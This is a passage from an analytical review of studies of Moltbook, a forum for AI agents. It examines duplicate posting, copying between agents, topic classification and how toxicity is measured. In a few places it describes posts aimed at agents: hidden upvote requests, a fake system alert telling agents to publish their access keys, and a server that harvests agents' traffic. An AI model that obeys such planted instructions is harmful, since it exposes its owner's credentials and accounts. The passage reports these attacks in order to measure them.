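It is well established that flooding was heavy, but the shares of particular accounts, including the 32.4% figure, are uncertain. Li's corpus has 447,043 comments for the two weeks, while Ayan counts 4.4 million on 5 February alone. If Li's corpus includes all of the four accounts' comments from that day, they made up less than 3% of the day's total, but it more likely includes only some of them. The largest commenter also differs between corpora. In *The Lobster Tank*, it is an account called Stromfee, with 15.3% of all interactions.

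### Scripts, instructions and models

Scripts are the best-supported explanation for exact duplicates in bulk. *The Lobster Tank* reports that one of the accounts behind the campaigns of 31 January posted "Hello all! happy to be here" 1,884 times. Nearly every copy contained a hidden request for upvotes, which seems to have failed, since the copies averaged 0.2 upvotes, against 3.8 for all posts. 10a Labs notes that the campaigns ran before Moltbook introduced its verification puzzles.

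Timing also suggests that scripts posted some of the comments. Stromfee made 51,174 comments in 23 days, 98% of them within ten seconds of the one before. An agent may write several comments during one heartbeat, but that routine is unlikely to produce 2,200 a day. Fast posting doesn't show who or what wrote the text, though, because a script can call a language model for each comment. That may be how Li's four accounts kept their wording so varied.

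Identical posts under different names are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found 4,300 texts that more than one agent had posted, 20,211 copies in all, and treat this as a sign that one operator controls several accounts. But the most common text, posted 2,411 times under 136 names, is a minting command with wording fixed by the protocol, so unconnected owners who wanted the same token would have produced the same text.

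Shared instructions can make posts similar but not identical. Moltbook's skill.md lists suggested topics, such as how the agent helped its human. Using keyword patterns, Li found that only 2.46% of posts match these suggestions, but this method would miss posts that followed a suggestion in different words.

Similar underlying models probably have a comparable effect. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same post may both answer "Great point!", but they are unlikely to produce the same long paragraph independently, because language models usually choose words with some randomness. Separating short texts from long ones would therefore help distinguish coincidence from copying, but none of the duplicate counts above does this.

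### Copying between agents

Agents may also copy what they read. The most detailed evidence comes from outside Moltbook. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki in May and June 2026. The wiki kept every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct what an agent could see before it wrote.

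They found that an agent picks an option with a probability close to that option's share of what it can see. A page that filled a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the choices. The same held for the words from which agents built their usernames and for competing ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. For wording, the rule is

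P(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) × ρ

where ρ is the share of form A among the uses in view. The two "floors", μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub>, are the probabilities that an agent writes A or B when it sees only the other form. They represent the model's own habits. For habits such as capitalisation, the two floors add up to 0.28 on average. Splitting that evenly, an agent that sees form A in 90% of cases writes it with probability 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.9, or 79%. For terms coined on the wiki the floors add up to only 0.09, and the same calculation gives 86%.

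Simulations based on this kind of copying produce a few very common choices and many rare ones, even though no agent prefers an option for its quality. For usernames, each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with probability 93% and otherwise invents it. The most common piece appears 477 times in the simulation and 432 times in the data. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% invention rate partly to fit this count, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. They also describe each of their three models as having a single free parameter, but the wording model has two fitted floors for each of 17 conventions.

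A laboratory result makes indiscriminate copying more plausible. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents in a search game copied other players' guesses more often than human participants did. How much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with its score (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that followed statistical search rules).

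On Moltbook, copying of this kind could spread a phrase or a post format from agent to agent without a script. It doesn't explain 1,884 identical greetings from one account well. The wiki agents also copied names and word forms rather than whole messages, and agents working on the same task at the same time may have made some of the same choices independently. Testing the model on Moltbook would require knowing which posts were in an agent's feed before it wrote, and the public corpora don't include that information.

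## What the agents write about

Apart from token operations and mass-produced copies, Moltbook has several hundred thousand posts in ordinary language. Researchers have sorted these by subject in two ways. Some use a codebook, a list of defined categories that people or a language model apply to each post. Others use a topic model, a program that groups similar texts without predefined categories, and then name the groups. The results vary widely. Identity, one of the themes Moltbook is best known for, is the subject of 7% of conversational posts by one count and appears in 68% of messages by another.

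### Sorting posts with a codebook

Jiang and colleagues took a random sample of 381 posts. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of them, compared their choices and settled on nine categories: identity, technology, socializing, economics, viewpoint (abstract opinions that aren't about the agent itself), promotion, politics, spam and "others". They then labelled the remaining posts. Each post gets one category, based on its main content.

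To measure how consistently they applied the categories, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of posts on which the two agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.80. Given the sizes of the categories, they would agree by chance on about 19% of posts, so a kappa of 0.80 means they agreed on roughly 84%. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.2, which labelled the whole corpus, matched the final labels on 350 of the 381 posts (91.86%).

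An 8% error rate is tolerable for categories with thousands of posts. A bigger problem is that spam is defined by behaviour, while most categories are defined by subject. One account, Hackerclaw, posted 4,535 near-identical slogans, about 10% of the corpus. The spam category has only 1,496 posts, so at least two thirds of the slogans are in other categories. The greeting that one account posted 1,884 times probably counts as socializing, the largest category. Other researchers can't easily remove these repeated posts, because the public version of the labels, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the names of the accounts that posted.

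Giving each post a single category also hides posts that fit more than one. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 300 posts by hand using four broad categories, allowing more than one per post, and assigned about 421 labels.

### How BERTopic finds topics

Most of the other studies use BERTopic, a free program that works in four steps:

1. **Embed.** BERTopic computes an embedding for each text. Ayan's have 384 numbers each.
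2. **Reduce dimensions.** With hundreds of numbers per text, most texts are about equally far apart, which makes groups hard to find. BERTopic therefore compresses the embeddings. Its default method, UMAP, tries to keep each text near its closest neighbours. UMAP hadn't finished after six hours on Ayan's data, so Ayan switched to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. The resulting 50 numbers per post retained 57.3% of the variance.
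3. **Cluster.** A second algorithm groups texts that lie close together. Each group is a topic.
4. **Extract keywords.** BERTopic scores every word in a topic by tf × log(1 + A / f), where tf is the word's count in that topic, f is its count in all topics together and A is the average number of words per topic.

The keyword formula gives higher scores to words that are common in one topic and rare elsewhere. Suppose an invented corpus has A = 100,000, and "memory" appears 2,000 times in a topic and 4,000 times overall, while "agent" appears 3,000 times in the topic and 400,000 times overall. Using natural logarithms, "memory" scores about 6,500 and "agent" about 670, so "memory" is the better label for the topic even though "agent" appears in it more often.

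The clustering step has the largest effect on the results. In k-means, a common algorithm, the user sets the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm places that many centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts and repeats. Ayan chose 300 clusters, so the average topic has about 2,700 posts (0.3% of the total) and the largest has 0.65%. With 150 clusters, the average share would double even though the posts were the same. Ayan also tried 200 and 400 clusters and found the same themes among the ten largest topics.

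Topics are narrower when there are more clusters relative to the number of texts. In *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Wieczorek (2026) found 60 topics in two runs on 357 science posts and their 2,526 replies, an average of at most 48 texts per topic. These topics separate details that a map of the whole forum would merge.

Density-based clustering, the other common approach, groups texts that are very similar and leaves the rest as outliers. In Ayan's trial on 100,000 posts, 52% were outliers. Percentages of the remaining posts would describe only about half of the conversation, and they would overrepresent templated posts, which are nearly identical to each other. For example, nearly a third of the clustered posts in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network study, are machine-generated boilerplate, including 193 that consist of "Verifying my identity for Fomolt"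 and a code. Another title, which appears 413 times in the data, is spread over four "topics".

K-means avoids outliers by assigning every post to a topic, even if the post fits none of them well. This better suits Ayan's aim of dividing up all conversational posts, but some of the resulting topics combine posts on different subjects.

### The main subjects

Ayan applied this method to the 815,735 conversational posts with any text and grouped the 300 topics into broad areas. The largest area, with 29.2% of the posts, is AI, agents and tooling, which includes coding, open-source projects and coordination between agents. Crypto and finance makes up 10.6%, and these posts discuss markets rather than token minting. Posts about Moltbook itself, such as how to gain karma, make up 8.7%, and posts about consciousness, identity and memory make up 7.4%. Social posts and non-English posts make up 3.4%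 each, and trust and governance 1.5%. The other 35.8% is spread across many smaller subjects, such as food, sport, quantum physics, religion and creative writing.

The long tail is probably too large, because Ayan grouped topics using what the paper calls a rough automatic classification of their keywords and put any topic that matched no named area into the tail. The borders between areas are also loose. For example, the sample post for the social area describes scheduling maintenance jobs overnight, which would fit tooling at least as well. Non-English posts form their own area, whatever their subject.

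In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used k-means to group 106,136 English post titles, dated up to 4 February, into 150 clusters. Two of the researchers then sorted the clusters by hand into six themes. The table compares these themes with Ayan's areas and with the nine codebook categories, which Zerhoudi and colleagues extended to 2.49 million posts and comments. The rows match only approximately, because each study used its own categories.

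| Subject | Ayan | Jiang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues | *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and tooling | 29.2% | 11.8% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Crypto and economics | 10.6% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Identity and consciousness | 7.4% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| Greetings and social talk | 3.4% | 32.4% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Abstract viewpoints | no such area | 20.3% | 21.4% | no such theme |
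| Promotion of projects | no such area | 10.0% | 16.9% | no such theme |
| Everything else | 49.4% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The studies' dates probably explain much of the variation in social talk. Jiang and colleagues cover only the launch days, when many agents' first post was an introduction, while Ayan's two months include many later posts by the same agents. Technology has a high share in Ayan's map partly because the map has no separate area for promotion, so a post announcing a new tool is likely to count under tooling.

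Dube and colleagues grouped the topics of 272,620 English posts into seven domains. Science and technology made up 28.0%, close to Ayan's figure for tooling, but economy and finance made up 22.8%, about twice Ayan's share for crypto and finance. Dube and colleagues don't describe filtering out token operations, so minting may account for some of the higher finance share.

Politics is rare in both studies that have a category for it. It makes up 1.4% of posts in Jiang and colleagues' corpus and 0.3% of posts and comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues'.

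### Why the share for identity varies so much

Holtz reports the highest figure, with 68.1% of unique messages containing at least one of 15 identity keywords. Some of the keywords are specific, such as "consciousness" and "sentient", but the list also includes "think", "feel", "mind", "self", "being" and "experience". "I think the API is down" would count as a message about identity. A list this long can match most messages even if each word is fairly rare. If each of the 15 appeared independently in 7.3% of messages, 68% of messages would contain at least one. In the same corpus, the word "consciousness" appears in about 6% of messages.

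Ayan's 7.4% is much lower because each post belongs to exactly one topic, and only topics mainly about consciousness, identity or memory count. A post about storing memories in files may belong to tooling instead. The same 60,618 posts make up 2.8% of all 2,194,643 posts, including the token operations.

| Source | What counts as identity | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayan | Topics about consciousness, identity or memory | All posts | 2.8% |
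| Ayan | The same topics | Conversational posts | 7.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Identity as the main content | Posts up to 31 January | 11.1% |
| Dube and colleagues | Topics about agents' own identity, capabilities or experiences | English posts, without low-content ones | 21.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Identity as the nearest category | Posts and comments | 22.5% |
| *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* | Clusters of titles about consciousness and identity | English post titles | 30.9% |
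| Holtz | Any of 15 keywords | Unique posts and comments | 68.1% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues use the same definition of identity as Jiang and colleagues but report twice the share. One reason is that 84% of their items are comments, so a busy thread about identity can count hundreds of times. The nearest-category rule may also inflate the share, because it puts even a vague reply such as "this resonates" in whichever category is closest. The share of texts in the catch-all category falls from 0.59% in the original labels to 0.01% in the extended ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no accuracy test for the extended labels, so it's unclear how much of the increase is real.

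*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* has a high share of identity posts, 30.9%, partly because none of its six themes is meant for philosophy that isn't about the agent itself. Jiang and colleagues' identity and viewpoint categories together make up almost the same share, 31.4%. The gap between Ayan's identity share and Jiang and colleagues' also narrows when Ayan's long tail is excluded, because identity makes up 11.6% of the posts in Ayan's named areas.

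Topics in which agents write about themselves make up 10.4% of the 733 topics but contain 21.3% of the posts, so they are about twice as large as the average topic. Dube and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents put extra effort into the subject. The difference in size doesn't establish that, because the clustering algorithm sets the boundaries between topics and tends to put similar posts into one big topic. If agents write about themselves in more uniform language than they use for other subjects, the same ratio could result without any special interest.

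The best-supported estimate is that 7% to 11% of conversational posts are mainly about the agent's own nature. Jiang and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement, and Ayan covers a longer period and excludes token operations. The share of posts that refer to the agent's own situation at all would be much higher. In Dube and colleagues' hand-coded sample, 103 of the 300 posts concern the agent's own work, but the sample was stratified, so it doesn't give a share for the whole forum. Wieczorek found that agents' own architecture, memory and learning are prevalent topics even in posts about science.

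No study has applied all these definitions to the same corpus, so their effect can't be fully separated from changes in the topic mix after launch.

### Whether submolts have subjects

If submolts work like Reddit's communities, posts in m/philosophy should be about philosophy. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that names like this mean little. They sorted posts into 13 topics and calculated the Shannon entropy of the 863 submolts that had enough posts:

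H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the submolt's posts on topic i. H is 0 if all posts have the same topic and reaches its maximum, log 13, if all topics are equally common. They call a submolt a "melting pot" if H is at least 2.0, which applies to 798 of the 863 (92.5%). Only 12 submolts score below 1.0.

The 2.0 threshold for melting pots allows a less even mix than the paper describes, which is nearly every topic in similar proportions. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. With base 2, the maximum score is 3.70, and four equally common topics are enough to score 2.0. A submolt with half its posts on one topic and the rest spread evenly over the other 12 would score 2.79 and count as a melting pot. With the natural logarithm, the maximum is 2.56, and the same submolt would score 1.94, just below the threshold. The median submolt does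 mix topics, but its most common one has 23% of the posts, three times what an equal split would give.

The scores also depend on the 13 topics, and the paper doesn't explain how it assigned posts to them. AI and technology is the most common topic in 79.7% of the submolts, including m/philosophy, where an agent's essay on machine consciousness could easily count under that topic.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* finds m/philosophy and m/crypto much more focused than Zerhoudi and colleagues do. In m/philosophy, 73% of posts fall under consciousness and identity, so the entropy over the paper's six themes is at most 1.47 bits. In m/crypto, 66% fall under economics, while Zerhoudi and colleagues find only 23% on cryptocurrency. The paper's data end a month earlier, but the choice of categories probably matters more. Six broad themes, drawn up from the agents' own posts, are bound to make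 submolts look more focused than 13 narrower ones. Both studies find a mix of topics in m/general.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit without sorting posts into categories. The Reddit data starts in January 2008, when Reddit had just let users create communities. For each community with at least 50 posts, the researchers embedded up to 200 post titles and averaged the embeddings to find the community's centre. They measured distances as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

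Titles within a submolt are typically closer to their centre than titles within a subreddit, so submolts are narrower, which seems to conflict with the melting-pot description. But submolts are also less distinct from one another, with an average distance between centres of 0.615, compared with 0.662 on Reddit. Both findings would make sense if agents in most submolts write about being agents. Submolts would then look uniform and similar to one another, and a classifier would label nearly all of them AI and technology.

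The difference between 0.615 and 0.662 is small, but resampling the communities suggests it isn't due to chance. Token minting could explain some of the most uniform submolts, but Ayan found only 15 submolts with more than 90% transactional posts. A more general problem is that Reddit in 2008 was mainly a site for sharing links. Many of its titles were headlines by different journalists, which would make them more varied than titles from a few language models.

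Submolt names are less informative than subreddit names. The average distance between a community's name and its centre is 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, and Moltbook's figure rose over the six months. Agents also seem less likely than Reddit users to choose communities by subject. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that share many commenters and measured how similar their centres are. The average similarity within these groups is 0.609 on Reddit, far above the 0.344 expected by chance, but 0.426 on Moltbook, only slightly above the 0.347 expected by chance.

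The best evidence that some submolts do have subjects comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, who studied 42 busy submolts in a later version of the Observatory Archive. They compared the word frequencies P and Q of each pair of submolts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

This measure is 0 if two submolts use every word equally often, and it rises as their word use diverges. The average over all pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.52 during the study. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because small samples of words differ more by chance and Moltbook had far fewer posts in later weeks. The paper's dates are also inconsistent, since it gives 6 May as the end of its data, but the last week it analyses is the 22nd of the year, at the end of May.

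Another test in the paper, which doesn't depend on the trend, shows that newcomers' first posts fit the submolts where they appear. For 21,849 pairs of a newcomer and a submolt, it compares the newcomer's first post with the centre of that submolt and with the centre of a random other submolt. The average cosine similarity is 0.47 for the chosen submolt and 0.34 for the random one, and the chosen submolt scores higher in 41 of the 42 cases.

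*Attraction, Not Adaptation* concludes that agents seek out communities that already match their style. The similarity scores don't establish this, because an agent that picked a community and then wrote to suit it would produce the same result. For example, an agent that writes about philosophy in m/philosophy might have written about trading in m/crypto. The agents' profile descriptions explain only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fit, which is consistent with both explanations.

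The 42 submolts hold only about 12% of the archive's posts. The study leaves out m/general, which has most of the conversational posts, and thousands of submolts too small or too quiet for their vocabulary to be measured reliably.

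## Sentiment and toxicity

Researchers measure the tone of posts as sentiment and as toxicity. Sentiment is whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. Toxicity is whatever a study's classifier or codebook counts as harmful, so its meaning varies between studies. A post's sentiment doesn't always match its toxicity. An annoyed bug report is negative but harmless, while one post that 10a Labs labelled malicious cheerfully offers "a gift for all AI agents", which is free access to Claude through a server whose owner could read everything an agent sends.

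In the largest study of toxicity on Moltbook, 27.6% of texts fall into a harmful category, but only 3.1% are toxic in the ordinary sense of insults, harassment or hate speech. Most of the other harmful texts are classified as "manipulative".

### Sentiment and emotion

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues ran two ready-made classifiers on the text of English posts dated up to 4 February. The first classified 64.65% of the posts as neutral, 25.41% as positive and 9.94% as negative. The second, which detects basic emotions, found none in 79.85% of posts, happiness in 15.87%, fear in 1.85% and anger in 1.59%. Surprise, disgust and sadness were each below 0.5%. Both classifiers score every label and keep only the highest, so a post that scores 45% neutral, 40% positive and 15% negative counts as neutral. The neutral share probably includes many mildly positive or negative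 posts for this reason.

Greetings and offers of help account for many of the positive posts. In the community engagement theme, 56.2% of posts are positive, as are 52.8% in the theme of assistance to humans. These two themes contain 21% of all posts but 46% of the positive ones. Of the posts about consciousness and identity, 75.4% are neutral. The classifier detects sadness in only 0.22% of them, even though agents in this theme often write about losing their memory between sessions.

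The overall figures depend on the mix of subjects. Agents introduced themselves mostly at launch, so the positive share has probably fallen. Token minting would raise the neutral share, because a classifier will almost certainly rate a minting command neutral. On 9 February, when Ayan found almost nothing but token operations, a classifier would rate nearly all posts neutral, regardless of how the agents talked to each other.

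Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, compared the tone of agents with that of people. They took 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT and had GPT-5.2 write further comments for them, either as a generic agent or as "personas" modelled on the writing styles of real Reddit users. They also collected 12,701 comments from 485 Moltbook threads. For sentiment they used VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative scores, adds the scores to a total *x*, and converts it to a number between −1 and 1:

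score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

The average sentiment score was 0.14 for people on Reddit, 0.22 for the personas, 0.29 for the generic agent and 0.34 for Moltbook. Part of the gap may come from length, since the formula gives longer texts more extreme scores. A comment with a total of 1 scores 0.25, while one twice as long with the same tone totals 2 and scores 0.46. Moltbook comments average 68 words, twice as many as the Reddit comments. But length can't be the only cause, because the personas wrote about as briefly as people did (36 words) and still scored higher.

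### The five-level scale

Most toxicity figures for Moltbook are based on a five-level scale by Jiang and colleagues, who labeled each post in their launch-week corpus with a toxicity level and a topic.

| Level | What it covers | Share of 44,376 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Normal discussion without risk or attacks | 73.0% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration or mild provocation | 8.4% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech, discrimination | 10.4% |
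| Manipulative | Love-bombing, fear appeals, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 6.7% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 1.4% |

In one edgy post, an agent announces itself with "Here to dominate". A manipulative post invites agents to join the "Church of MEOWL" and claims that its token holders will be spared when Skynet rises. A malicious post uses a fake system alert to tell agents to publish their access keys.

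The top three levels add up to 18.6%. Jiang and colleagues also state that more than a quarter of posts carry some risk, but that figure includes edgy posts. It is close to the larger study's 27.6% only by coincidence.

The two annotators found toxicity much harder to judge than topic. On their first 100 posts, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for topic but only 0.44 for toxicity. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote the codebook and labelled the same posts again, which raised kappa for toxicity to 0.75. On the remaining 281 posts it was 0.71. Because most posts are safe, two annotators would agree on roughly 56% of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 87%.

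The 91.86% accuracy reported for GPT-5.2's labels doesn't separate topic from toxicity. If it describes toxicity, it is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every post safe would already be about 73% accurate. It is also weak evidence of accuracy on malicious posts, because at a rate of 1.4%, the 381 posts in the test would include only about five.

### A single hour on 31 January

Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, agents made about 7,490 posts, and GPT-5.2 put 4,995 of them in the top three levels. Agents made 3,987 of the corpus's 4,634 toxic posts in that hour. Jiang and colleagues compare the episode to deindividuation, in which people in a crowd lose their individual judgement.

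Spam explains it better. 10a Labs found that at 16:06 the account Hackerclaw posted 4,999 copies of a slogan that included "No more humans" within one minute. At 16:33 the campaign with the "happy to be here" greeting and hidden upvote request added 1,019 posts, close to the 975 that GPT-5.2 labeled manipulative in that hour. Words typical of manipulative posts in the corpus also include "happy", "upvote" and "this_post_id", which fit the greeting and the fake API calls attached to it. 10a Labs thinks one operator was probably behind both campaigns.

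Without that hour, the toxic share drops from 10.4% to 1.8%, and the share for the top three levels from 18.6% to 8.8%. It would drop further without the other 865 copies of the greeting, which the campaign posted over the rest of the day.

Busier hours also had a larger share of harmful posts in general, with a correlation of 0.77. The rank correlation, which is insensitive to outliers, is equally high, so a single extreme hour can't explain the result. But the quietest hours, with ten posts or fewer, came mainly from the first days after launch, before Moltbook was widely known. Spammers and scammers arriving later along with everyone else could create the correlation even if crowds don't make agents more hostile.

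### Extending the labels to 2.5 million texts

Zerhoudi and colleagues used these labels to classify 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments. As with topics, they found 20 centres among the labelled posts at each level, 100 in all, and gave every other text the level of its most similar centre.

The method has no minimum margin and no "unclear" option, so it would label a post about protecting crypto wallets malicious if the post's similarity were 0.71 to the nearest malicious centre and 0.70 to the nearest safe one.

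By this method, 39.2% of the texts are safe, 33.2% edgy, 3.1% toxic, 17.3% manipulative and 7.2% malicious. The top three levels together contain 688,418 texts, or 27.6% of the total. Of these, 63% are manipulative, 26% malicious and 11% toxic.

The safe share is little more than half of what it was in the original labels, and the malicious share is five times as high. Some of this may be a real change, since the original labels cover only posts from the launch days and 84% of the new texts are comments. But the method is probably also biased towards rare levels. Every level gets 20 centres, so each safe centre represents about 1,620 labelled posts and each malicious one about 32. The malicious centres can therefore lie much closer to particular kinds of text, and a harmless post on a similar subject may be closer to one of them than to the broad average of a safe group.

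### What separates 27.6% from 3%

10a Labs used a language model to separate benign posts from the rest, then to label the rest as toxic, manipulative or malicious, choosing the most severe label that applied. Its definitions follow the wording of Jiang and colleagues almost exactly, but it has no "edgy" level. The table compares the results.

| Source | Texts | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | All three |
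|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| The same, without the flooded hour | about 36,890 posts | 1.8% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2,494,810 posts and comments | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

(The total for 10a Labs includes 0.2% of posts that the model called harmful without choosing a category.)

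Excluding the flooded hour, the three studies found toxicity rates between 1.8% and 3.7%. The highest rate, from 10a Labs, may be inflated by the "No more humans" campaign, which had 5,295 posts, compared with 8,453 toxic posts in the whole dataset. If the model labelled every campaign post toxic, the rate for all other posts is 1.4%.

Whether Moltbook looks mostly civil or alarmingly harmful depends mainly on whether manipulation counts. In the largest study, the manipulative level accounts for about 70% of the gap between 27.6% and 3.1%, and the malicious level accounts for the rest. The manipulative level is also the least certain. 10a Labs warns that its version may capture too much, and the three studies report very different rates for it despite sharing a definition. That definition is open to interpretation. "Love-bombing" could describe a cult's recruitment drive or an enthusiastic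 welcome, and "anti-human" could describe a threat, a joke or a line in a story.

A search for slurs would be much narrower than any of these categories, since it would miss insults made only of ordinary words. Detoxify, the classifier that Chakraborty and colleagues used, is broader than a slur search but narrower than these categories. It was trained on Wikipedia comments that people had rated for rudeness, threats and similar offences, and it gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.108 for people on Reddit, 0.035 for the personas, 0.028 for the generic agent and 0.013 for Moltbook.

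These are average scores and not shares of toxic comments, although an average does limit the share. If more than 2.6% of comments scored above 0.5, those comments alone would push the average above 0.013. The same calculation gives a limit of 21.6% for the Reddit threads. (Each thread has equal weight in these averages, so the limits also treat threads equally.)

On this measure, Moltbook is far more polite than Reddit. The comparison is rough, because the threads on the two sites aren't matched by subject and the Reddit sample includes only threads with at least 50 comments. The simulated agents are a better-controlled test because they replied to the same 120 Reddit posts as the people, and they also scored far lower than the people did. When the generic agent joined after 25 human comments, its comments scored only 0.012 higher than when it saw just the original post.

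### How false positives add up

When harmful posts are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 1% of posts are truly harmful, that the classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity), and that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts (its false-positive rate). Among 10,000 posts:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 495 of them.

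It flags 585 posts in total, or 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Only 90 of those 585 flags, about 15%, are right.

If the two error rates are known, the calculation also works backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Zerhoudi and colleagues label 3.1% of texts toxic. Again assuming a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be 3.4% with no false positives, 1.3% with a false-positive rate of 2%, and zero with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. False-positive rates of 2% to 3% would be respectable for most classifiers, but they could account for most or all of the texts labeled toxic, so the estimate is unreliable.

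As with the topic labels, Zerhoudi and colleagues report no error rates. 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts and describes the classifier as reliable outside the manipulative category, but gives no numbers. Its analysts also used the reviewed posts to improve the prompts, so a score on those posts would overstate the final version's accuracy. The expert review of posts labeled malicious can remove false positives, but it can't find malicious posts that the model labeled benign.

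### Topics with the most harmful labels

Posts are labeled harmful much more often in some topics than in others. Jiang et al. and Zerhoudi et al. use the same topics and levels, so their results should be comparable, but the results agree closely only on socializing.

| Topic | Safe posts, Jiang and colleagues | Safe posts and comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 93.1% | 66.9% |
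| Socializing | 71.8% | 68.3% |
| Abstract viewpoints | 50.2% | 10.0% |
| Politics | 39.7% | 0.2% |

The figure for politics is hard to believe, because it means that only about 17 of 7,642 political texts were safe. One example of political content in the original labels is a harmless post praising the German politician Olaf Scholz's long-term strategy. About half of the political texts in the extended labels are edgy, which the codebook describes as harmless. Both studies find that politics has the highest share of toxic texts, at 36% to 37%, but it is also one of the smallest topics.

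In the original labels, 30.3% of viewpoint posts are toxic, mostly because of the flooded hour. Outside that hour, the corpus has 647 toxic posts across all topics, so even if all 647 were viewpoint posts, the topic's toxicity rate would be at most 11%.

Malicious labels are most common in economics, where scams would be expected, but the rate there is 6.3% in the original study's labels and 48.5% in the extended study's. Besides the problem with its method, the extended study must have an error in at least one of its tables. Its malicious rates for economics, promotion and technology, applied to the published topic sizes, imply about 236,000 malicious texts, but it counts only 179,136 across all topics.

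Identity has the highest manipulative share in the extended labels, at 38.3%. This figure is probably too high, since it would mean that more than a third of what agents write about memory and consciousness is an attempt to pressure other agents. Manipulative posts in the launch week may have often mentioned what agents are and what they owe to humans, in which case the method would label later posts on the same theme as manipulative because they resemble those earlier posts.

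### Tools built for human text

Embeddings mainly capture a text's topic, but harm often depends on its author's intent. A fake alert written to get agents to share their keys and a warning about that alert share most of their content and will probably have similar embeddings. Under the original labels, the typical words of malicious posts are "security", "token" and "wallet", which a careful agent would also use to warn others.

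Role-play also complicates counts of manipulative posts. Agents on Moltbook declare themselves kings, found churches and announce the end of human rule, and much of this will count as manipulation under a codebook that lists anti-human rhetoric and demands for obedience. An estimate of how many posts might influence a gullible agent may reasonably include parody, since an agent could take it seriously, but the same count would be misleading as a measure of what agents intend.

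A tool trained on human arguments can also rate ordinary technical phrases as violent, such as "kill a process", "execute a command", "drop a table" or "inject code". Li and colleagues' sentiment results suggest that such vocabulary affects scores, since the nouns that lean negative in posts about security are words for attacks, vulnerabilities and risk. A post that explains how to prevent an attack can easily score as negative.

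Missing a harmful post matters more for safety than flagging a harmless one. Detoxify would not flag a polite request to paste configuration data into a reply as rude, yet the request may expose the owner's accounts. Moltbook's very low Detoxify score is therefore good evidence that its posts are civil, but almost no evidence that the platform is secure. A large language model with a detailed codebook can take context into account and should do better than simpler tools on all of these problems. Testing this on Moltbook text would require a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts, labelled by people who know the platform's jargon and jokes.

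### Ten accounts and a fifth of the flags

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 141,258, or 20.5%, of the texts in the top three levels. These ten accounts were also extremely active overall. Dividing each one's flagged texts by its flag rate gives a combined output of about 276,000 texts, or 11% of all texts in the data. Their share of flagged texts is therefore less than twice their share of all texts, and without them the flagged share would still be 24.7%.

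The ten accounts differ a lot. Two have flag rates of 94% and 99%. Six others look very similar, each with between 13,000 and 17,000 flagged texts and a flag rate of 63% to 66%, which suggests a shared operator or set of instructions. The account with the most flagged texts, 22,447, is the one whose comments have an average similarity of 0.934. Only 35% of its output was flagged, and because its comments are so alike, misclassifying one template could add thousands of false positives.

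A few accounts also dominate some kinds of malicious post in the data from 10a Labs. The largest group, automated trading signals that the analysts consider a scam, makes up 6.1% of the malicious posts and came from two accounts. False predictions that civilisation will collapse make up 5.4% and also came from two accounts. By contrast, crypto scam links make up 3.3% and came from 112 accounts.

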